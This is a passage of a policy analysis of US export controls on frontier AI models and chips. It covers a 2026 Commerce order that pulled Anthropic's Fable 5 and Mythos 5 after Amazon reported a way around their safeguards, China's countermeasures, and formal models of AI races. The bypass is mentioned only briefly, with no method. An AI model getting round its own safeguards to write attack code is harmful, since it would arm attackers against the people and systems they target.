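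However, it is doubtful that the models were controlled technology. The law defines technology as information necessary for developing, producing or using another item, and the letter did not identify such an item. The government might answer that the models' output matters more than the models. The Commerce Control List already covers some tools and know-how for breaking into computers, and a model that writes working attack code for a foreign user might be supplying them. But this argument would support controlling only certain answers, and most of what Fable 5 produces has nothing to do with hacking.

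Treating access to a model as an export has even less support. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. The Senate was still considering the Remote Access Security Act, which also suggests that BIS did not yet have the power to control remote access. As Tech Policy Press points out, the rules are written for a discrete transfer of an identifiable item from one party to another, whereas anyone can use a hosted model at any time.

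The order's worldwide scope is a separate problem. An essay for the Harvard Law Review calls it odd that Commerce cited a provision about military intelligence users from certain countries and then barred all foreign nationals. The letter didn't explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. The risk of diversion might justify covering customers in third countries, since Anthropic knew little about many of them. But it is a poor reason to cover foreign engineers whom the company had hired and could supervise in its own offices.

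The government had a fairly strong argument that it could act by letter, but a weak one that using a hosted model is an export. BIS seems to have preferred a safer legal argument in November, when it based its own remote access rule on the chips.

One customer, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, asked a judge to set the order aside, arguing partly that it exceeded the department's statutory authority. Such cases are hard to win because Congress exempted decisions under ECRA from most of the usual judicial review of agencies. The withdrawal of the order also left little for a court to lift, though Legion could point out that Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose it. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, and got its models back sooner than it probably would have through a lawsuit.

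### OpenAI's staged release

On 26 June, the day of the second letter to Anthropic, OpenAI announced a limited release of its next model, GPT-5.6. It had shown officials what the model could do and, at their request, offered it first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI called this a short-term step and the strongest path to a wider release within weeks.

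OpenAI said publicly that it did not think such a process should become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers". The National Law Review says that OpenAI reportedly gave the government a right of approval over certain customers.

GPT-5.6 has no known licence requirement, and the request was formally voluntary. But OpenAI had just seen the government take a competitor's best models off the market with a letter. An official had told The Information, a news site, that other companies were unlikely to face restrictions like Anthropic's, according to a Reuters report carried by insider.gr. The comment may have been meant to reassure companies, but it also suggested that each company's treatment would depend on its behaviour.

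### Cyber capability, an old dispute or haste

The administration says it issued the order because there was a dangerous weakness that Anthropic would not deal with. David Sacks, co-chair of Trump's council of science advisers and formerly the White House's AI adviser, wrote the next day that officials had been reluctant to act but did so because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" and said staff had claimed that Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat or any refusal, and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

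The timing supports the view that officials were worried about cyberattacks. They acted the same week they heard from Amazon, and they relented after Anthropic blocked the technique. They also asked OpenAI, with which they had no comparable quarrel, to hold back a model because of its capabilities. However, this worry doesn't explain why the order left Americans free to use the models, since an American criminal could have exploited the weakness as easily as a foreign one. Officials may have chosen export control mainly because it was the quickest power they had.

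Anthropic was already in a dispute with the government before the June order. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes because it feared these could include fully automated killing and mass domestic surveillance. On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A judge blocked parts of these measures a month later, and the litigation was ongoing in June. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, described the June order as a "standardless export letter" based on disputed technical facts and personality conflicts.

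There is little evidence that officials used the weakness as a pretext to punish Anthropic. Reuters reported that the earlier dispute had been easing in parts of the government, and several departments had spent weeks working with the company on AI security. Officials also lifted the control after 18 days, although keeping it would have done Anthropic enormous damage just before its share sale. More plausibly, the dispute made officials who already considered the company difficult quicker to interpret a request for technical details as a refusal. The government treated OpenAI differently, which is consistent with this, though OpenAI also had two weeks to learn from Anthropic's experience.

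Haste best explains the order's form. Officials at first gave Anthropic only verbal evidence, and its technical staff met them in person after the models were offline. The order's legal citation did not match the people it covered. Technology policy expert Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California called the action "not well thought-out" and pointed out that it stopped Canadians and Britons at Anthropic from doing research. Lutnick exempted these employees two weeks later, which he could have done from the start if anyone had considered them. Including them deliberately would have been strange, since the company needed its engineers to repair the safeguards.

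The most likely account combines these explanations. Amazon's report caused the order, mistrust led officials to compel the company after one day of phone calls, and haste made the order far broader than the problem. The government's internal messages from 12 June could change this assessment, particularly if they show what officials asked Anthropic to do and how it replied.

Amodei had argued earlier that month that the government should be able to block a model that independent testing found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against arbitrary decisions. In its statement on the order, Anthropic repeated that it wanted such a power, set out in law and based on technical facts. But it added that if the government recalled every model with a narrow weakness of this kind, no developer could release anything new.

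### How allies read the shutdown

In the days after signing the letter, Lutnick was in France with Trump for the G7 summit. At a lunch there with Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, French President Emmanuel Macron warned about a United States that "from one day to the next can turn off the switch". According to the National Law Review, Macron said this would harm American AI companies as well as the economies that build on their products.

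Macron's argument was commercial, and the two chief executives had reason to take it seriously. A French bank that loses a model overnight, for reasons unrelated to France, will hesitate to build its next system on an American model. Woodward and Rogoyski, who work at a British university, drew a similar lesson for security. They describe access to the best models as a privilege that the producing country grants and can withdraw within days, "without regard to alliances". Businesses and public bodies in friendly countries had lost the models with no warning and no contractual remedy.

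Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but this cooperation with Washington gave Britain no assurance of access. Read literally, the order barred the institute's British staff from using the model without an American licence.

The practical harm was smaller than these reactions might suggest. Anthropic's other models kept working throughout, and Woodward and Rogoyski regard the security risk as a future one, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings that defenders can fix without a frontier model. The European Union had already announced its spending on AI infrastructure in early 2025, so the episode at most gave supporters of such projects a better argument.

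Allies have few alternatives. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used for frontier AI, and according to the National Law Review, France's Mistral is the only company elsewhere that analysts consistently describe as close to the frontier. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access, pool their resources regionally, and keep open-weight models in reserve. In 2026 the best open-weight models were mostly Chinese. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June, around the time Fable 5 was offline, and CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

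## How Beijing read the controls and what it did

In June 2026, allied governments worried about losing American models that their companies already used. China had no such access to lose, because OpenAI and Anthropic did not offer their models there, but its officials had for years condemned almost every American technology control, often in identical phrases.

China's costly steps, such as stopping its own companies from selling to American customers, are more revealing. But retaliating against a US control is different from deciding to develop AI or chips faster, and China could do either without the other.

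Most of the official statements come from two ministries. The foreign ministry's spokespeople answer journalists' questions on almost everything at regular briefings. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) administers China's own export controls, so it can carry out many of the threats it makes.

### From the WTO complaint to the gallium ban

The day after BIS announced the October 2022 chip controls, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused the United States of abusing export controls to preserve its hegemony in science and technology. Chinese officials already had a public statement of the motive from Sullivan, who had said three weeks earlier that he wanted the largest possible lead.

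On 12 December, MOFCOM filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The first step is consultations, after which the complaining country can ask a panel to rule. The United States answered that the controls concerned national security, which the WTO had no authority to judge. WTO panels had rejected that argument three days earlier in disputes over American steel tariffs, and Washington had dismissed their rulings. Even if China had won, the United States could have appealed to a body that had no judges left. The dispute stalled at the consultation stage. The complaint was closer to a protest than to retaliation because it required little of China.

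In March 2023 Xi Jinping told a meeting of political advisers that Western countries led by the United States were pursuing "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. This is the best public evidence that Xi saw American policy as an attempt to hold China back. But he was describing the whole relationship and did not single out chips or AI.

Beijing began taking stronger measures that spring. In May 2023 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying the products of Micron, an American maker of memory chips. On 3 July MOFCOM announced that exporters would need licences to send gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, to any country. The announcement came nearly nine months after the American chip controls but only three days after the Netherlands, under American pressure, published its own restrictions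 on chipmaking equipment. Beijing was probably responding to the spread of the controls to American allies as much as to the original rule. The foreign ministry denied that the licences were aimed at any country, but Wei Jianguo, a former vice minister of commerce, called them "just a start".

The interval was shorter that autumn. BIS revised the chip controls on 17 October 2023, and three days later China announced that it would require licences for certain graphite products. The day after the revision, Xi launched an initiative on global AI governance that opposed using technological monopolies and coercive measures to disrupt AI supply chains. Officials could hardly have drafted it in a day in response to the revision, but they may well have had the 2022 rule in mind.

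The clearest retaliation came in December 2024. On 28 November, a journalist had asked China's Commerce Ministry about reports that Washington would soon blacklist as many as 200 Chinese chip companies. Its spokesperson, He Yadong, replied that China opposed "overstretching the concept of national security" (MOFCOM, 2024). On 2 December, BIS put 140 organisations on the Entity List and restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need. The next day, MOFCOM issued Announcement No. 46. Its first clause banned exports of any dual-use item to American military users. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) summarises the second clause, under which China would in principle not permit exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and would check the users of graphite more strictly.

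MOFCOM gave national security and non-proliferation as its reasons. But the ban came within a day of Biden's chip restrictions and applied only to the United States, and analysts widely saw it as retaliation, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Officials had evidently prepared, because new regulations on dual-use exports had taken effect on 1 December. In practice the ban changed less than its wording suggests. Reuters found that China had exported no gallium or germanium to the United States in the first ten months of 2024, so the licensing system may already have blocked most of the trade that the ban covered. A long ban could still hurt the United States, because China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to American government estimates cited in The Straits Times' *China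 extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

On the same day as the ban, four Chinese industry associations warned their members that American chips were no longer safe or reliable. On 9 December, China's market regulator opened an antitrust investigation of Nvidia.

### The weight control and capability reports

Chinese officials noticed the control on model weights. On 13 January 2025, the day the Biden administration announced the AI diffusion rule, MOFCOM objected that it tightened controls on "AI chips and model parameters", according to China Daily's *China firmly opposes US restrictions on AI exports* (2025). BIS also used the word "parameters" for the controlled item. But the ministry spent more of its statement on third countries, saying the rule would obstruct their normal trade with China. It also noted that American technology companies were unhappy with the rule.

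When a reporter asked about the rule the next day, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun referred to MOFCOM's response and added the usual charge that Washington was "abusing export controls to maliciously suppress China" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on January 14, 2025*, 2025).

Beijing took no known countermeasure against the control on model weights. On 16 January MOFCOM said it would look into complaints that subsidised American companies were selling older types of chip too cheaply in China, but these complaints did not concern AI models.

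China had good reason to care less about the weight control than about the rest of the rule. No American developer was offering to send its best weights to a Chinese company, and OpenAI had blocked Chinese users of its API in July 2024. The weight control therefore took little away from China, but the chip quotas threatened data centres in South-East Asia and the Gulf that Chinese companies could use.

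Specialists in Beijing still studied the weight control. The China Center for Information Industry Development (赛迪智库), a think tank under the industry ministry, translated the main parts of the rule, including ECCN 4E091, in *人工智能扩散框架* (2025). The translators described the rule as strengthening American control over advanced chips and AI models, and hoped their work would help the "relevant departments" in China. They dated the translation 19 May 2025, six days after the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Either the translation had taken months to appear, or the translators expected some of the rule to return.

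After that, Chinese reactions hardly mention weights. When BIS deleted the control in November 2026, MOFCOM's statement on the new rule dealt only with chips. Chinese lawyers also paid the deletion little attention. AnJie Broad's *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), a guide for companies that rent computing power abroad, lists it among changes that the firm considered important but outside the guide's subject.

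China is not known to have protested Biden's 2023 requirement to report large training runs, or the agreements under which American officials test unreleased models. Neither applied to Chinese laboratories. China also had its own system. Since August 2023, many companies offering generative AI to the public have had to file their algorithms with the authorities and undergo security assessments, although these mostly concern content.

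In September 2026, MOFCOM responded to an American report about capabilities in which the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract abilities from Claude and GPT through distillation. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that the ministry answered that many AI companies use the technique and that the United States wanted a "monopoly of the AI industry". The ministry rejected the accusation of theft but did not object to American officials learning what American models can do.

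### Rare earths and the H20

On 4 April 2025 China began to require licences for exports of seven rare earth elements, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and other products. On 9 April the American government told Nvidia to obtain licences for the H20, so the Chinese control cannot have been a response to that. Voice of America links the Chinese control to the tariffs Trump announced on 2 April on goods from most of the world.

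The Chinese control was a response to tariffs, but it later helped to loosen the American control on the H20 chip. Foreign carmakers ran short of magnets within weeks, and Lutnick said in July that renewed H20 sales were part of a deal over magnets. This bargaining worked better than the complaint at the WTO.

MOFCOM also won a smaller change in May, or at least claimed some part in it. When BIS dropped the diffusion rule, it first wrote that using Huawei's Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated American export controls, then softened this to a warning about risk. Global Times' *China urges US to correct Huawei chip curbs* (2025) reports that Chinese officials had raised the matter through the trade talks that had just begun in Geneva. The ministry said the guidance was still discriminatory and interfered with how Chinese companies used Chinese chips inside China.

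Beijing did not welcome the H20's return, which suggests that its main aim was not to obtain as much computing power as possible. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip, which the company denied. The *Financial Times* reported that Chinese officials had taken offence at Lutnick's remark that the United States should sell enough to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. In September, according to the newspaper, the regulator told large companies to cancel orders for another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. Reuters reported in November that data centres with state funding had to use domestic chips, and that projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove any foreign ones.

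These steps look like industrial policy, probably meant to stop Chinese companies from settling on Nvidia's chips instead of Huawei's. They cannot have been retaliation for a new restriction on the H20, because Washington had just eased its policy. Officials may also have wanted something to bargain with, since China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding against Nvidia on 15 September, while US and Chinese negotiators were meeting in Madrid.

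Much the same happened after Trump approved H200 sales to China in December 2025. Reuters reported in January that Chinese customs officials had told agents the chip was not permitted, and two weeks later that Beijing had approved a first batch for some large companies. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent still described a "paucity" of orders and attributed it to China's efforts to build its own chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He had an interest in playing down sales that some in Congress disliked, but the small number of deliveries supports his account.

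### The October 2025 rules and the truce

On 29 September 2025 BIS extended its blacklist to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies. According to BOL's *China acusa EUA de ampliar sanções e ameaçar cadeias globais* (2025), MOFCOM called this "extremely harmful" and an abuse of export controls. It also promised to take the measures needed to defend Chinese companies, and it acted ten days later.

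Beijing modelled its new rare-earth rules on the American ones. Foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for 0.1 per cent or more of their value. The ministry also said it would review case by case any applications involving the most advanced chips, or AI with potential military uses. This was the closest any Chinese countermeasure came to AI itself, though the rules still controlled materials rather than models.

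MOFCOM defended the rules by pointing to restrictions Washington had introduced since the Madrid talks, including its subsidiary rule. This is better evidence of retaliation than timing alone. Trump threatened an extra tariff of 100 per cent. After he met Xi in South Korea at the end of October, China suspended the October rules for a year, before the part on foreign-made goods had taken effect. It also suspended its ban on gallium and the other minerals, and the United States suspended its subsidiary rule. The April 2025 licence requirements and the ban on supplying the American military stayed in place.

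### The Anthropic order and Chinese open models

On 4 June 2026, MOFCOM objected again to US chip controls. BIS had just clarified that sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed licences, and a MOFCOM spokesperson urged Washington to correct its "erroneous practices", according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*. The order restricting Anthropic's models followed eight days later and was far more unusual, but neither ministry appears to have protested prominently against it.

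Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reported the end of the restriction in about five neutral sentences. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai published *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) within three days of the order. It discusses the order together with an essay on AI policy that Amodei had published just before, and treats the two as a turn in policy worth explaining.

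Beijing had good reason to stay quiet. Few people in China could lawfully use the two models already, and Anthropic had barred companies with majority Chinese ownership the previous September. Most of the harm fell on America's allies. The order also drew attention to the models that Chinese companies were giving away. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, saw an opportunity for cheaper models, particularly those from China.

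Chinese models were well placed to benefit. The National Law Review reported that by mid-2026 they handled about 61 per cent of the text that passed through OpenRouter, a service that sends users' requests to different models. Developers had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times. Even some national AI projects meant to reduce dependence on other countries, including Singapore's SEA-LION and the United Arab Emirates' K2 Think, used them.

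The developers of the Chinese models released that summer had started work long before Lutnick wrote his letter. GLM-5.2 appeared at about the same time as the order and Kimi K3 a month later, but such models take months to train and test, so their release was not China's answer to the order. China's five-year plan of March 2021 had already encouraged open-source communities, and DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that publishing its models was more a matter of culture than of business.

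Chinese officials reacted more sharply to Amodei in September, when he published another essay. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes him as writing that continued limits on chips and other measures could "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly". KPBS reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson called this fearmongering and a *Global Times* editorial called it a "Cold War playbook". A senior Chinese security official had also accused "certain nations" of using their AI advantages to hinder other countries' innovation. None of these remarks concerned a new American control. They show that Chinese officials and state media thought the existing controls were meant to contain China, and in this case a prominent American had said as much.

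### Limits on exporting Chinese AI

China restricts exports of some AI technology, but it began doing so for a different reason. In August 2020, weeks after Trump ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) added recommendation algorithms and several speech technologies to its list of technologies that cannot be exported without permission. This gave Beijing a veto over the sale.

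Beijing's more recent steps have concerned people and companies. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they might reveal confidential information. In January 2026 MOFCOM said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and foreign investment.

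China has no known equivalent of the American weight control. Through July 2026, its leading developers kept publishing their best weights for anyone to download, including the American armed forces. Beijing would probably have stopped this if it regarded weights as a strategic asset to be kept at home. It seems to have decided that the influence gained from foreign users was worth more, at least while American companies had better models.

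### The November 2026 rule and the AI dialogue

BIS announced its restrictions on remote access to chips on 16 November 2026, two days before Asia-Pacific leaders met in Shenzhen. MOFCOM replied the next day that the rule departed from what Trump and Xi had agreed. According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, it asked for consultations and said China would take countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way". Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* reported that the foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion".

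A week later, on 24 November, instead of retaliating, China extended the suspension of its minerals ban from 28 November to 27 January 2027. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an academy attached to MOFCOM, called this "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, was more cautious, telling Voice of America that the extension lasts only two months, roughly matches the expiry of the tariff truce, and leaves China's general licensing system in place. Beijing can therefore still bring the ban back in January, and its restraint in November does not prove that it accepted the rule.

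Several analysts thought Chinese officials held back because they saw the rule as the product of a quarrel in Washington. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that Beijing recognised the divisions in the administration, which gave it a reason to stay close to the president. Chen Hong of East China Normal University told Global Times that domestic political pressure and "departmental power struggles" were driving American policy. If officials share this view, they have more reason to wait for Trump to overrule a control instead of treating it as a settled decision to escalate.

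Other Chinese scholars were less hopeful about the wider rivalry. Zhu Feng, a dean at Nanjing University, called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year but told NDTV that it would not change America's basic choice to compete with China.

Trump and Xi had meanwhile agreed at their September summit in Washington to create a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Bessent said on 10 November that the two governments would warn each other directly about serious incidents and exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him. He wanted the talks to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

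The first session was expected around the Shenzhen summit, but it is unclear whether officials held it. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. The Chinese account was compatible but broader. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a Xinhua report that Xi had called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control.

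The dialogue is evidence against the idea that each American control makes China less willing to cooperate. But the two countries had talked before while the controls kept growing. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and the Chinese side complained about American restrictions. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 16 days later the United States blacklisted 140 organisations. An agreement to compare testing methods would be new, because it would let each government learn how the other judges what a model can do. Either government might still withhold results that reveal its own weaknesses.

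### Whether the controls made China speed up

Several large Chinese programmes for chips and AI came soon after American controls, but the policy behind them predates the controls. The table lists the main programmes. The chip funds are state funds that invest in Chinese chip companies.

| Decision | Date | Size or aim | Nearest American measure before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First national chip fund | September 2014 | 139 billion yuan | None on this scale |
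| National AI plan | July 2017 | Lead the world in AI by 2030 | None on this scale |
| Second chip fund | October 2019 | 204 billion yuan | Huawei joins the Entity List, five months earlier |
| Third chip fund | May 2024 | 344 billion yuan | Revised chip controls, seven months earlier |
| National AI fund | January 2025 | 60 billion yuan | AI diffusion rule, four days earlier |
| Communist Party proposals for the 2026–2030 plan | October 2025 | "Extraordinary measures" for chips and other key technologies | Subsidiary rule, less than a month earlier |

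China set its aim of leading the world in AI five years before the first chip control. BIS cited this aim as a reason for acting in 2022, so the control was partly a response to China's plan. China's national AI fund of 60 billion yuan came four days after the diffusion rule, but officials could not have designed it in that time.

The third chip fund is a more plausible response to the controls. It was about as large as the first two combined, and officials had 19 months after October 2022 to plan it. But the second fund had been about 50 per cent larger than the first, so the third would probably have grown anyway. The central government's science budget rose by only 2 per cent in 2023, the first full budget after the October controls, then by 10 per cent in both 2024 and 2025. The faster growth could be a delayed reaction to the controls or a recovery from tight pandemic budgets. These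 figures cover all of science, so they are weak evidence about AI spending.

The party's proposals of October 2025 use stronger language, calling for extraordinary measures to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in chips, basic software and other fields. This urgency is hard to explain without the American controls, although the drafting must have begun well before the subsidiary rule that September. Years of controls probably raised the priority and budget of a chip programme that China would have pursued anyway. There is much less evidence that they sped up work on AI models, where private companies made most of the decisions and the shortage of chips held those companies back.

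Chinese commentators often predicted that US controls would speed up domestic innovation. When Biden announced the diffusion rule, *US export control on AI tech draws criticism* (Fan, 2025) cited experts who said it would push Chinese companies to "double down on indigenous innovation" and put more resources into AI chips. The state press can use such predictions to portray controls as futile to Washington and to reassure readers at home. Some of the predictions came true for chipmakers. Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips, reported revenue of 2.9 billion yuan for the first half of 2025, more than forty times as much as a year earlier, as customers looked for alternatives to Nvidia.

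Chinese companies bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia H20s while they could, and regulators had to tell them to stop. The American controls and Beijing's pressure both moved business to Cambricon and Huawei, which hurt the laboratories that wanted the better American chips.

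## What the cases have in common and where they differ

China retaliated hardest against American controls on chips and companies, and barely reacted to the controls on AI models. The evidence about what American officials knew of AI capabilities, however, is best for the two controls on models and thin for the chip rules. The table compares eight decisions. Its fourth column covers only what AI developers told the government in confidence about their own models.

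| Decision | What officials knew | Channel | Confidential report from a developer | What the control depended on | China's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, October 2022 | China used supercomputers for weapons and AI for surveillance | Intelligence and earlier findings on Chinese organisations | No duty to report yet | Chip power and connection speed | Complaint at the WTO |
| Chip revision, October 2023 | Permitted chips could train models almost as well as banned ones | Press, public comments, intelligence | No duty to report yet | Chip power and density | Graphite licences three days later |
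| Weight control, January 2025 | A forecast that the next models would be more dangerous | Public reports and unnamed government experts | Yes, but BIS cited none | Training compute | Protest only |
| H20 restriction, April 2025 | The H20 had fast memory | Chip specifications | None known | Memory and connection speed | None distinguishable from the tariff dispute |
| Withdrawal of the weight control, May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 came close to o1 on some tests | Public results | Earlier reports existed, but the duty had ended | Not applicable | Objection to guidance on Huawei chips issued the same day |
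| H20 and H200 sales, July and December 2025 | Estimates of Huawei's output | Mostly unpublished | None known | Chip power and American sales | Pressure on companies not to buy |
| Anthropic order, June 2026 | A way around Fable 5's safeguards | Amazon | Yes, but Amazon's report set off the order | Two named models | No prominent protest |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Chinese companies rented chips abroad | Visible imports and rentals | None known | Total chip power rented | Threat of countermeasures, then a longer minerals truce |

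### The four links, case by case

Officials certainly had information about what AI models could do before two of these decisions. Developers had reported test results to the Commerce Department before BIS wrote the weight control, and Anthropic has confirmed that the government knew of Amazon's findings before it restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). If this is true, officials received reassuring evidence a few days before they received alarming evidence.

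*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that almost all public information about the order is second-hand, and that much of it comes from people with a stake in the story. At least one security researcher who saw the underlying work called it defensive research and rejected the word "jailbreak" (a way around a model's safeguards). For the chip decisions, the documented information is about hardware or how buyers were obtaining it.

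Evidence that information changed officials' minds is scarcer. BIS stated in 2023 that it had learned how well the permitted chips could train models, which is as close as any agency came to admitting a change of view. The evidence in the Anthropic case is indirect but strong, because officials let the launch go ahead on 9 June and wanted the model offline on 12 June. Nobody has published comparable before-and-after evidence for the weight control. Officials had called AI a military danger since 2022, and the companies' reports may only have confirmed that view.

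The link between what officials believed and what they controlled is documented for the 2023 revision, in which BIS removed the condition that Nvidia had designed around. The November 2026 rule fits what officials had learned about rented chips nearly as well. For the Anthropic order, the evidence is that Lutnick named the two affected models and relented after Anthropic blocked the technique. Journalists who saw copies of his letter described it differently. Reuters reported that he noted a risk of military intelligence services in China or Russia using the models, while Bloomberg reported, in The Straits Times, that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Both reports can be right if he named the risk that the regulation mentions but left out the evidence for it.

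For the weight control this link is missing. Biden had chosen the threshold before any developer reported under his order, and BIS kept it.

China retaliated against American controls with its minerals ban of December 2024 and its rare-earth rules of October 2025, but no known Chinese measure responded to the weight control or the Anthropic order. The one case with good evidence for the first three links, in which a report about a model quickly led to a control, therefore has almost no evidence for the fourth, escalation. Nobody has shown that a report about a model played a part in the cases where Beijing did retaliate.

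### Why knowing more can make a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) also addresses the worry that information about capabilities feeds a race, using a mathematical model. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

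A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake, the second team has to choose a level of safety at least Δ below the leader's, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. The second team stays out of the contest as long as that is at least as good:

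(1 − e) × s ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ / e

The leader therefore chooses s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 1 and the lead is 0.2, the leader takes so few precautions that the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. With a lead of 0.8, the chance is 20 per cent. The leader's capability does not affect this result, because only its lead over the next team matters.

If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams take precautions and weak ones cut corners. A weak team wins only against a weaker one, so the winner will have cut corners only if both teams are weak. Once capabilities are public, strong teams also cut corners when they are close in capability, and teams are close more often than they are both weak. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to two teams with enmity of 1. A higher μ means that differences in skill matter more relative to what a team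 gains by dropping its precautions.

| μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

The figures are chances of disaster under invented conditions, so only their order matters. Ignorance is always safest in this model, but public knowledge isn't always worst. With μ and enmity both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78 per cent when each team knows only its own capability and 67 per cent when everyone knows both teams' capabilities.

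In this model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They call a state's capability minus its safety its performance, k, and give state 1 this chance of beating state 2:

chance of winning = e^(m × k₁) / (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity, and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A state whose performance is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55 per cent of the time when m is 1, 73 per cent when m is 5 and 88 per cent when m is 10.

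Disclosure may show states that they are far apart, which leads them to compete less, or that they are close, which leads them to cut corners to get ahead. In a decisive race, the second effect is stronger because a small sacrifice of safety greatly improves the chance of winning. When luck matters more, the same sacrifice helps little, and open information is safer because without it a state that wrongly fears it is behind may take extra risks. In one simulation by Emery-Xu and colleagues, public information became more dangerous than private information when m passed about 6.

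The paper illustrates this with four historical cases. In the 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles without proof. The United States believed it was behind and built quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 missiles while the Soviet Union had four. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, publicly showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa built nuclear weapons secretly and set off no race. Most states without nuclear weapons can see how far behind they are and do not try to catch up. These examples were chosen to fit the model, so they show how it works but don't test it.

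For the United States and China, the inputs point towards danger. Chinese models are about seven months behind on public benchmarks, which is fairly close, and enmity is high. It is uncertain how decisive an AI lead would be. Publishing the gap encourages both sides to cut corners if a lead of a few months would settle the rivalry, but it may calm Chinese laboratories if they can catch up later without much harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that exaggerated claims of rapid, certain progress can raise the risk, since states act on how decisive they believe the race is.

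### A government that learns about its own companies

Neither model covers the situation American officials faced, in which they learned about an American company from a confidential report and Beijing learned nothing. The closest equivalent is a team that discovers its own capability. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team that learns it is strong takes more precautions than one that learns it is weak, but never more than a team that knows nothing. Taken literally, this result is an argument against collecting capability reports.

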